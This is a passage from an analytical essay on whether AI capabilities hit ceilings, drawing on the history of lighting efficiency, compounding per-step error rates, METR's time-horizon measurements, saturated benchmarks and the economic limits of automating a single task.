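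Checking a diagnosis is slow as well. The correct diagnosis may become clear only after an operation or months of treatment, and sometimes it never does, so even the one in the patient's file may be wrong. Any headroom in diagnosis will probably take longer to find than headroom in code, even if there is as much of it.

A program can write a thousand drafts before a novelist finishes the first page, but somebody then has to read them. Bloom contrasts mathematics, where people can agree on whether a proof is right, with creative writing, where they can argue forever about whether a story is well written. Without an agreed score, a program has no easy way to tell which of its drafts is best.

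Some kinds of writing can be scored. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far a text moved its readers' opinions, and the AI beat elite debaters by a wide margin. Advertisements can be judged by their sales, and instruction manuals by whether users manage to assemble the shelf. If the list is right, machines will pull ahead in these kinds of writing sooner than in novels. The list doesn't show whether the best novelists are near a ceiling. Nobody has measured that, and the lack of a good measure isn't evidence that the ceiling is low.

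### Are these tasks unusual?

Chess, code optimisation and theorem proving are a biased sample of tasks. Researchers like to work on tasks with clear scores, machines learn such tasks most easily, and the successes become the standard examples of what machines can do. They are therefore a poor guide to how much AI could improve the average job. This bias supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tasks like chess are relatively rare.

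Newman accepts that human ability may be close to a fundamental limit on some tasks, but he doubts that this is true of any particular task. Evolution shaped the brain for things like making simple tools and getting along with other people, so it would be a strange coincidence if the same brain were also nearly perfect at running a research programme. Even where evolution pushed hard in one direction, it was limited to living tissue, which is why a racing car is faster than a cheetah. He also suspects that more tasks will come to resemble chess as people find ways to apply machines' speed and memory to them. The bar exam used to seem like a good test of human expertise, and Lean has already made much of mathematics more like chess.

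This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people are close to the best possible thinkers. It is a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument about forecasting rests mainly on chance. No machine can predict a fair coin toss better than a person can, and the same is true of any task where the remaining human error is irreducible, however badly evolution prepared us for it.

Shah and colleagues looked for principled arguments that AI would stop improving once it matched the best people, and found none. They add that many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike human ones, so human limits are less likely to apply to them. But they argue only that progress need not stop at the human level. Most of their evidence outside games would be consistent with a system that beat the best person by 1% and never improved again. Their argument is stronger as a case against AI systems being limited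 to human ability than as a case for tasks having high ceilings.

The tasks most unlike chess are those that call for judgement about what to do next, and Anthropic has some early evidence on one of them. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models suggest a next step without access to what happened later. Another Claude model, which had access to the outcome, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, the AI's suggestion was rated higher only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at catching researchers' mistakes, but there is little sign so far that they can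 improve on researchers' good decisions.

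## How redefining a task raises its ceiling

The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, so nobody can raise the ceiling by playing something else. Practical tasks can be redefined, because someone who asks for a better candle usually wants light and would gladly take a lamp instead. Premise 1, that a task has an upper limit, is probably true of any task once somebody has described it, but "make a better candle" and "light a room" have very different limits. (An agent that steers events instead of predicting them escapes a low ceiling in a similar way.) Lighting is a good case for working out how much the limits differ, because it has a long record of prices and a known physical limit.

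### From candles to LEDs

A lumen measures light by how bright it looks to the human eye, and a candle gives off about 13 of them. Lumens per watt measures how much light a source gives for the energy it uses. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus burned wood and sesame oil in front of a light meter to find out how much light people once got for their work, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. In *Do real output and real wage measures capture reality*, Nordhaus (1996) used the history of lighting to argue that official statistics understate progress. He chose the wide description of the task by pricing light itself, whatever produced it.

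The last figure in the table is for a bulb made by the lighting company Signify and comes from Gaines (2022), *Signify Ultra Efficient Bulbs*. The other figures are Nordhaus's, as reported by HumanProgress in *Lighting costs near nothing now*.

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.002 |
| Candle made from whale wax | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
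| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |
| LED bulb, 2021 | 210 |

Someone who worked only on candles would have seen very little of this improvement. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, British candles gave 0.028 lumens per watt in 1700 and 0.08 in 1900, a nearly threefold gain. The average for all British lighting rose from 0.03 in 1700 to 25 in 2000, more than 800-fold, mainly because people switched light sources.

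The labour needed to obtain light fell even further. Nordhaus estimates that 1,000 lumen-hours (slightly more than an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour) took 58 hours of labour to obtain in the Stone Age, 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. That is a 45,000-fold fall between 1800 and 1992. Lighting efficiency rose only 900-fold in that time, according to a passage by Nordhaus quoted by AIER, an American economics institute. The remaining factor of 50 must come mostly from wages rising faster than the price of energy. Light could therefore keep getting cheaper even if lamps stopped improving.

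### The ceiling on light itself

The wider task has a ceiling too. The eye is most sensitive to yellowish green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres, and a lamp that turned all its electricity into that light would give 683 lumens per watt. No lamp can do better, because the definition of the lumen fixes that figure. But few people would want such a lamp, since everything in the room would look green or black.

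White light has to include red and blue, which the eye sees less well, so its ceiling is lower. *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light* (Murphy, 2013) puts it at 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on how much deep red and blue the lamp leaves out. It also cites a calculation that a mixture of four pure colours could reach 408, though small errors in the mixture would make coloured objects look wrong. A report for the US Department of Energy, *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities* (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), gives about 414 for a lamp with no losses.

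Signify's bulb therefore reaches about half the maximum possible efficiency for white light. Efficiency has risen about 2,000-fold since the whale-wax candle, but it can only about double again.

Murphy's calculations also show why the older methods fell so far short. Candles and filament bulbs both make light by heating something until it glows, and hot objects give off mostly invisible infrared radiation. At 2,800 kelvin, an ideal glowing object emits only 6% of its radiation as visible light and gives 15 lumens per watt. The best temperature is about 6,600 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, and even then it would give only 96 lumens per watt. So the ceiling for glowing objects is less than half of what an LED bulb now achieves.

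| Task as described | Ceiling (lumens per watt) |
|---|---|
| Make an ideal object glow with heat | 96 |
| Make white light by any method | about 414 |
| Make light of any colour | 683 |

The task could be described more broadly still, as helping people see. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate that in some rooms only one in a million of the photons a lamp emits reaches anyone's eye. Aiming light better can save energy even without a better lamp. LED street lights can light a road to the required level with about half as much light as older lamps, because less of it misses the road. A miner's headlamp takes this further by pointing where the wearer looks, but few people would want to use one at dinner.

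### What people will accept instead

Redefinition needs some limit, because otherwise people could remove any ceiling by describing the task more broadly, such as calling cooking "making people happy", or keep any ceiling by describing the task so narrowly that only the current method counts. A reasonable test is whether the people who wanted the original result would accept the new one instead. Most candle buyers accepted lamps, but people who light candles in church or on a birthday cake did not, so the candle's ceiling still applies for them.

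A live string quartet is economists' usual example of work that hardly improves. Four players spend 40 minutes on a piece, as they did when the composer was alive, and playing it in half the time would not be progress. A larger hall lets the same work serve more listeners, but only until the people at the back can't hear. Redefining the task as "let people hear the music" raises the ceiling enormously, because a recording can reach millions of people at almost no extra cost. But people who own the recording still buy tickets because they want to be in the room while four people play, and a machine that played every note better wouldn't give them that. Similarly, people still watch human chess champions, although a laptop could beat them.

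A haircut is hard to improve for a different reason, which is that the customer has to be there. Many customers would be happy to let a machine cut their hair, so the barber's half-hour of work could fall to nothing, but the customer's half-hour is harder to remove. A robot that finished in ten minutes would save the customer 20 minutes, and an infinitely fast one would save only ten more. If the task is redefined as "keep my hair short", the options include home clippers, or a drug that stops hair growing at a chosen length. Nobody has invented such a drug, and customers who come partly for the conversation wouldn't want it.

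The ceiling argument is strongest for services like these, and for a birthday dinner that someone's father cooks, however ordinary cooking changes. Better methods can make such services more comfortable or bring them to more people, but removing the human act would remove part of what the customer wanted.

### One method after another

Progress with a single method often follows an S-curve. The logistic curve has the formula

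E(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where E is the efficiency in year t, L is the method's ceiling, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and m is the year in which the method is halfway to its ceiling. When one method levels off, a different one with a larger L may take over.

Suppose the first lamp has a ceiling of 0.1 lumens per watt, and every 50 years a new method raises the ceiling tenfold. After 150 years, the best lamp reaches 100 lumens per watt, an average growth of 4.7% a year. Apart from some bumps, this looks like exponential growth. But to continue the trend, the next method would have to reach 1,000 lumens per watt, which is impossible. Nobody could have predicted this from the first 150 years of the curve, because the limit comes from the physics of light.

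Real lighting has come close to the same point. Nordhaus estimated that its efficiency grew by 3.5% a year from 1800 to 1992. At that rate, bulbs would go from 210 to 414 lumens per watt in about 20 years, and the trend would then have to stop.

Pattison and colleagues expect one more change of method before then. Nearly all white LEDs shine blue light through phosphors, materials that turn some of the blue into other colours. The best of these LEDs gave 185 lumens per watt in 2020 under a standard test. (Signify's bulb does better because it uses more LEDs and runs each at lower power.) Pattison and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the progress of this method, which reaches 228 in 2025 and 246 in 2030, then levels off at a practical limit of about 250. Mixing the light of separate red, green, blue and amber LEDs gave only 138 in 2020, because green and amber LEDs waste so much energy,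 but this method has a practical limit of about 330. In the projections it overtakes phosphors in the early 2030s. These are targets, and they depend on somebody making a much better green LED.

Particle accelerators are a more dramatic example. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how each type of accelerator improved exponentially up to a ceiling, after which physicists introduced another type. Accelerator energies rose by a factor of ten billion in 60 years, doubling about every 22 months.

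Some researchers consider this the normal pattern. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that performance improves exponentially in the long run if one follows the record-breakers across a whole field of technology, even though individual products level off. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% a year, which doubles performance every 23 years, to 65% a year, which doubles it every 17 months.

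This evidence probably makes technological progress look more regular than it is. A record can't go down, and researchers may be less likely to study fields in which no successor technology appeared. Lighting looks much less regular over a longer period. Nordhaus estimated that it improved by 0.04% a year, or one doubling every 1,700 years, between the oil lamps of Babylon and the candles of the early nineteenth century. The physical ceiling was just as high then, but nobody had found a way to get much closer to it.

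### Can AI supply the next method?

Finding a new method is also a task, and people may be far from its ceiling. If AI turned out to be very good at this task, it would invent the lamp, and the low ceiling on candles would hardly matter.

Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that AI could gather the know-how spread among a firm's workers. He also applies this idea to rare earths, which Chinese companies have spent four decades learning to refine with small tricks that their rivals can't copy overnight. An AI system that watched American refiners could suggest one small experiment after another. Many would fail, but the successes would add up. This might help lagging firms catch up and make the leaders' processes cheaper, but it needn't produce a method with a higher ceiling. Smith's more speculative "cloud laws" might produce one if plasma or turbulent air turned out to follow them, because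 AI could then use them in technologies that people would never have invented.

However, the writer Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". Developing a better lamp takes new facts from laboratory experiments. The limit may not matter in mathematics, where results can be proved without experiments and AI has already found methods that people had missed.

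Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

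Even a method that works takes time to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David's finding that electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little from electrification until their owners rearranged them around production lines, which also meant changing how they organised and trained workers.

LEDs offer some support for this view. In *R&D Challenges*, the US Department of Energy expected around 2012 that LEDs would reach their limit of around 250 lumens per watt by about 2020. The figure for 2020 was 185, though the two figures may assume different test conditions. Engineers knew their target and roughly how far they could go, but progress was still slower than they had hoped. Pattison and colleagues want more research into how the way a material is made affects the light it gives, which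 people learn largely by making and testing samples.

Efficient bulbs have also been slow to replace ordinary ones. Signify's 2021 bulb can't be dimmed or run on a 110-volt supply, and Gaines complained that American rules did not then allow household bulbs of that shape to exceed 200 lumens per watt. EMSD's *LED Lamps*, a Hong Kong government register, lists one lamp for 2026 at 110 lumens per watt and several at around 170. Some of these limits may be easing, since the manufacturer Radium now advertises a range above 210 that includes dimmable models.

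People who expect AI to raise ceilings would have to show that it can do so in a field that depends on physical experiments. Researchers could ask two teams to make green LEDs more efficient, with the same equipment and budget, and give only one team the AI. If the team with the AI succeeded much sooner, or with far fewer samples, a shortage of intelligence must have been holding the work back. The AI would have to succeed repeatedly, because the claim is that it can keep finding methods with higher ceilings, even if each is harder to find than the last.

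Everyone agrees that experiments and factories matter, so the sceptics need evidence that a field doesn't speed up when good ideas become plentiful, such as a growing queue of promising designs that nobody has the equipment to test. They would also have to explain why AI couldn't shorten the queue by simulating some of the experiments or choosing the most informative ones. Slow adoption is a weaker argument for a low ceiling, because it only delays the gains. Electricity, for example, transformed factories once their owners had rebuilt them.

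## How the choice of scale makes progress look bounded or exponential

Most tasks that AI systems do have no natural unit of measurement, unlike a lamp's efficiency, which is measured in lumens per watt. Anyone drawing a capability curve therefore has to choose what to plot, and the same progress can level off on one scale and rise steeply on another.

Suppose a caterer spoils one plate in 20 and, after some practice, one in 1,000. Her success rate has risen from 95% to 99.9%, an improvement of about 5% that leaves almost nothing to gain. But she now spoils a fiftieth as many plates. A guest who eats one plate will probably never notice the difference, while a host who wants every plate to be faultless will, because the share of 100-plate banquets with no spoiled plates has risen from 0.6% to 90%.

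If p is the chance of getting each step right, and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. The number of steps she completes half the time is

n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step | 95% | 99.9% | up 5% |
| Failures per 1,000 steps | 50 | 1 | down fiftyfold |
| Chance of 100 steps without a mistake | 0.6% | 90% | up about 150-fold |
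| Steps completed half the time | 13.5 | 693 | up 51-fold |

The caterer's progress looks bounded in the first row and exponential in the last, and both descriptions are accurate. Which row matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a guest with a bad plate can get another, the first row is almost all that matters. In a mathematical proof, one false step can ruin everything after it, so the lower rows matter more.

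The last row can grow without limit only if the failure rate can keep falling towards zero. If bad eggs that look fine from outside spoil one plate in 100, however good the cook is, p can't exceed 99% and the last row stops at 69. Changing the scale therefore doesn't remove a ceiling, but it can show that a ceiling just above today's accuracy leaves room for much longer chains of work.

### From accuracy to length

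*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can make AI progress look slower than it is. Doubling the number of steps a system can complete half the time requires roughly halving its error rate per step. Going from 10 steps to 20 takes a rise in accuracy from 93.3% to 96.6%, while going from 80 to 160 takes a rise from 99.1% to 99.6%, which would hardly show on a graph. Task length could therefore grow exponentially for years while the gains in accuracy shrink towards zero.

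"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested language models on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. A model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one of the words, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, although a test of the first turn alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

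In another version, the model received all the words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. They let the models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes are independent, these results imply accuracies per word of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5 would then be less than a fifth of a percentage point more accurate per word than Gemini, yet its list was 18 times as long.

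Adding up a list is a very artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long practical work. In practical work, the plan itself may be wrong, and several different plans may be right.

### When mistakes are not independent

The running total also shows the formula failing. A model that stayed 99% accurate would have lasted about 69 turns. Qwen3-32B started nearly perfect but lasted fewer than 15, so its accuracy must have dropped.

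One cause is the presence of earlier mistakes in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made, probably because language models learn to continue a text in the style in which it began. Larger models still had this problem. Thinking removed it, at least in the Qwen3 models, which were as accurate after a record of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Deleting the old answers from the record helped the other models too.

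Correcting mistakes has the opposite effect. If the caterer spoils one plate in 20 but catches and replaces nine out of ten of those, only one plate in 200 reaches the table spoiled. The number of plates in a row that she has a 50% chance of serving without a mistake rises from 13.5 to 138, although she cooks no better. This only works when somebody can spot the mistake and has time to fix it, as when a programmer runs a test and tries again. A cook who finds that a soup is too salty just before serving it can't take the salt out.

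Failures may also cluster by task. Suppose a system gets every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, the same as the caterer's, but it finishes 95% of its 100-step tasks rather than 0.6%. Average accuracy per step therefore doesn't determine how long a task a system can do, so researchers have to test the system on long tasks.

### How METR measures length

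METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, does this for software. It reports a time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version of January 2026 has 228 of them.
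2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure.
3. An AI system attempts each task about six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the task's length, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

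chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If β is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. In the original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, but both were doubling about every seven months.

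Progress has since been faster. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole series, which starts in 2019, and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. It warned at the same time that the latest models failed few of its tasks, and it now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for which METR estimated about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more when models fail few tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

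The horizon measures task length at a fixed success rate, not the quality of the result. If METR tested robot cooks, its tasks might range from frying an egg to catering a two-day wedding. A robot whose eggs improved from edible to delicious would not lengthen its horizon, since both eggs pass. Cooking a perfect egg every time wouldn't lengthen it either. The robot would have to succeed at longer jobs, not just many short ones. METR regards 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work could be divided among 1,000 people. The prototypical long task is debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem.

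METR has also tried a metric that takes quality into account. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken roughly $2,500 worth of their work. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on that record, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. Skilled people had already searched hard for improvements, as they had in Google's data centres.

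### Is there a half-life?

Kwa and colleagues did not explain why success should fall with length in the way it does. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that each system has a constant chance of failing during every minute of work, counted in human time. Its success then decays like a radioactive element, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

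If mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the work, a system that completes one day's work in half of its attempts would complete two days' work in a quarter of them. This is the caterer's formula with minutes in place of plates.

Ord tested the assumption of a constant failure rate against METR's figures. A constant rate implies an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error. Across six AI systems, his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one parameter fewer. It did not fit the human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts success on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. People may be better at recovering from their mistakes. But the group also contained people of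 different ability, and that alone would make the average success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, a system's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, is only about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

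chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the timescale and k shows how the failure rate changes during a task. It is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. As Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, k was below 1 for every AI system, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. That makes the 99% horizon shorter still. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows these horizons, although much useful work requires that kind of reliability.

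The failure rate may only appear to fall as tasks go on. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of one hour for half the tasks and ten hours for the rest. The system then succeeds on 25% of tasks that take ten hours and 12.5% of tasks that take twenty. If all tasks shared a single constant rate, 25% at ten hours would become 6% at twenty. The rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes at these lengths are on the easier tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't distinguish a failure rate that really falls from a mix of easy and hard tasks, however much data METR collects.

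Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes as work goes on. If the rate is constant, doing a one-hour task twice without failing is exactly as hard as doing a two-hour task once. If the rate falls, the two short tasks are harder because each has a risky beginning, and if it rises, they are easier. Zhao made this comparison with METR's records and found no sign of a falling rate in any model. For the five most capable models in the older set of records, the rate seemed to rise. Results from the newer set were similar overall, but they were not clear for any leading model when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

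This is a preprint, AI assistants did much of its mathematics, and the result depends on treating a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a person needs. So the evidence doesn't establish that mistakes are independent or identify what assumption should replace independence, and any forecast of very reliable AI that starts from the 50% horizon depends on a guess.

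### Tests that run out of questions

A horizon that doubles regularly can also produce a score that levels off. Suppose the 50% horizon starts at 30 minutes and doubles every four months, and β is 1. The last column below shows the system's score on a test with only eight-hour tasks.

| Month | 50% horizon | Doublings so far | Score on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 0 | 6% |
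| 8 | 2 hours | 2 | 20% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 24 | 32 hours | 6 | 80% |
| 32 | 128 hours | 8 | 94% |

The second column grows exponentially, the third follows a straight line and the fourth is an S-curve. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude after month 24 that progress was fading, even though the system's rate of improvement had not changed. Any score capped at 100% must eventually flatten if it keeps rising, so we can't infer anything from the flattening about the task outside the test.

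Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, covered almost the whole curve in fourteen months. When the test launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, but the correction couldn't explain such a large difference.

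The odds of solving a problem rose from about 1:19 to about 41:1. Another improvement of the same size in the odds would lift the score to 99.997%, but a test with 43 problems is too small to distinguish that from 100%. Mathematics still has plenty of room for progress, since in the same season Astra solved only two of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős conjectures with one attempt at each.

One way around this problem is to use an index without a fixed top. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests by estimating both how able each AI system is and how hard each test is. A system earns a high score by succeeding where other systems fail. When every system passes one test, harder tests can still separate the best systems, as long as some systems have taken both. Epoch AI gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167.

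However, the points mean nothing outside the index. Like Elo ratings, they have no natural zero, and nobody can tell whether the latest 17-point rise is worth more than the previous one. A straight-line rise in the index is also consistent with exponential growth, since the straight line and the exponential in the table above describe the same system.

Nguyen and Fithian have shown that something like this is true of METR's plot. They estimated the difficulty of each of METR's tasks from which AI systems passed it, then compared difficulty with the time humans take. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. When they plotted the systems' estimated ability instead of their horizons, it followed almost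 the same line as METR's published figures. They don't dispute the steady trend, but it may measure general ability at these tasks more faithfully than it measures human time.

An open-ended scale also needs hard enough tasks. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so they can't show whether a system that passes nearly every task has a horizon of 50 hours or 500. *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were also few tasks in the middle of the range, with just 14 covering the stretch from one to four hours that mattered most in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. METR (2026) acknowledges that because its curve has only two parameters, a system that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter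 80% horizon.

### The case for an S-curve

Exponential growth in a physical world has to end eventually, so the dispute is about when. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that METR's figures supported a plateau just as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean AI was already more than halfway to the plateau.

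They also offered a reason. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training on large amounts of text and one from later training in step-by-step reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. They prove that a product of several S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. The past trend would then be a series of separate breakthroughs, as when one kind of lamp replaced another, and it would end when the breakthroughs stopped.

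Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes (root-mean-square error), and METR's exponential missed by about 18. The comparison unfairly favours the S-curve because they chose it to minimise errors in minutes. METR worked with logarithms, which penalise a two-minute forecast for a model with a one-minute horizon as heavily as an eight-hour forecast for a model with a four-hour horizon. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues mention both problems and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

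METR replies that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The following curves all start at one hour and initially grow at nearly the same rate. The last two are logistic, with ceilings of 1,000 and 100 hours.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
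|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 15.8 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 91 hours |

After four doublings the curves differ by about two hours, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 61 hours wide, so such a measurement could not distinguish between them. The objection applies equally to reading the exponential as evidence that no ceiling is near. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted straight, accelerating, flexible and saturating curves to the models' abilities, and found that the forecasts depended heavily on the choice of curve and that the data provided little basis for choosing one.

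### What later models did

Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve was wrong. Newer models give a rough check on it, though they can't settle where the ceiling is. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve passes within about 20 minutes of that figure, so its ceiling can't be much above five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within days of their paper's publication, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring. METR had by then moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's figure to about three and a half hours, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap.

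METR's original exponential was also too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to four hours by April 2026, but Mythos Preview managed at least four times that. A doubling time of 131 days gives about nine and a half hours, which is still too low, even though METR calculated that rate after seeing most of the models in between. So an exponential has held up better than an early plateau, but progress has been faster than either doubling time predicted.

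Ge and colleagues' two-part model is harder to judge. It stayed close to METR's slower trend until July 2026, so it was also far too low by the spring, but its distinctive prediction was a plateau after July. In November, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau in the summer of 2026, at least on tasks where a program can check the answer. Defenders of the model could reply that another breakthrough had arrived on time, but to make the model testable they would have to say beforehand what counts as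 a breakthrough.

The new results were much weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Witkin had complained in January, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks were unrealistic because a program marks them, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalise mistakes. METR had itself listed these differences from real work, and it expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

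Company records suggest the same. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the real research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success are far shorter than METR's trend would suggest. Between June and October 2026, their length also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of that trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and people choose which work to give to AI. If OpenAI's researchers give better models harder problems, the success rate on real work could stay level while the models improve. METR avoids this by keeping its tasks fixed, but those tasks leave out most of what makes real work difficult.

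## From better tasks to a larger economy

The gain in a country's output depends on how much of its effort goes into the tasks that improve. Nobody can predict that gain from a longer time horizon or a tastier burger alone. Suppose cooking takes 5% of all the labour, equipment and materials in an economy, and then a machine reduces that to zero. People can move the freed 5% to their other activities. Those activities already use the other 95% and take as much effort as before, so they can grow by at most 5/95, or about 5.3%.

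If an activity uses a share s of all resources and then comes to need none, while everything else stays as hard as before, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

| Share of resources the activity takes | Largest possible output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

This bound applies when people want things in fixed proportions, such as one dinner an evening whatever it costs. The gain could be larger if people would replace other things with more of what has become free, and smaller if the cooks can't do other jobs.

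Improving many tasks matters more than excelling at any one. In an economy with ten activities of equal size, making one of them free raises output by 11%, while making all ten 20% cheaper raises it by 25%.

The arithmetic counts against premise 3, that what AI adds is quality above the human level. A machine that cooks as well as an ordinary cook and costs nothing delivers the whole 5.3% gain. A machine that costs as much as a cook and makes every dinner 5% better adds 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. So a low ceiling on quality rules out only the smaller of the two gains.

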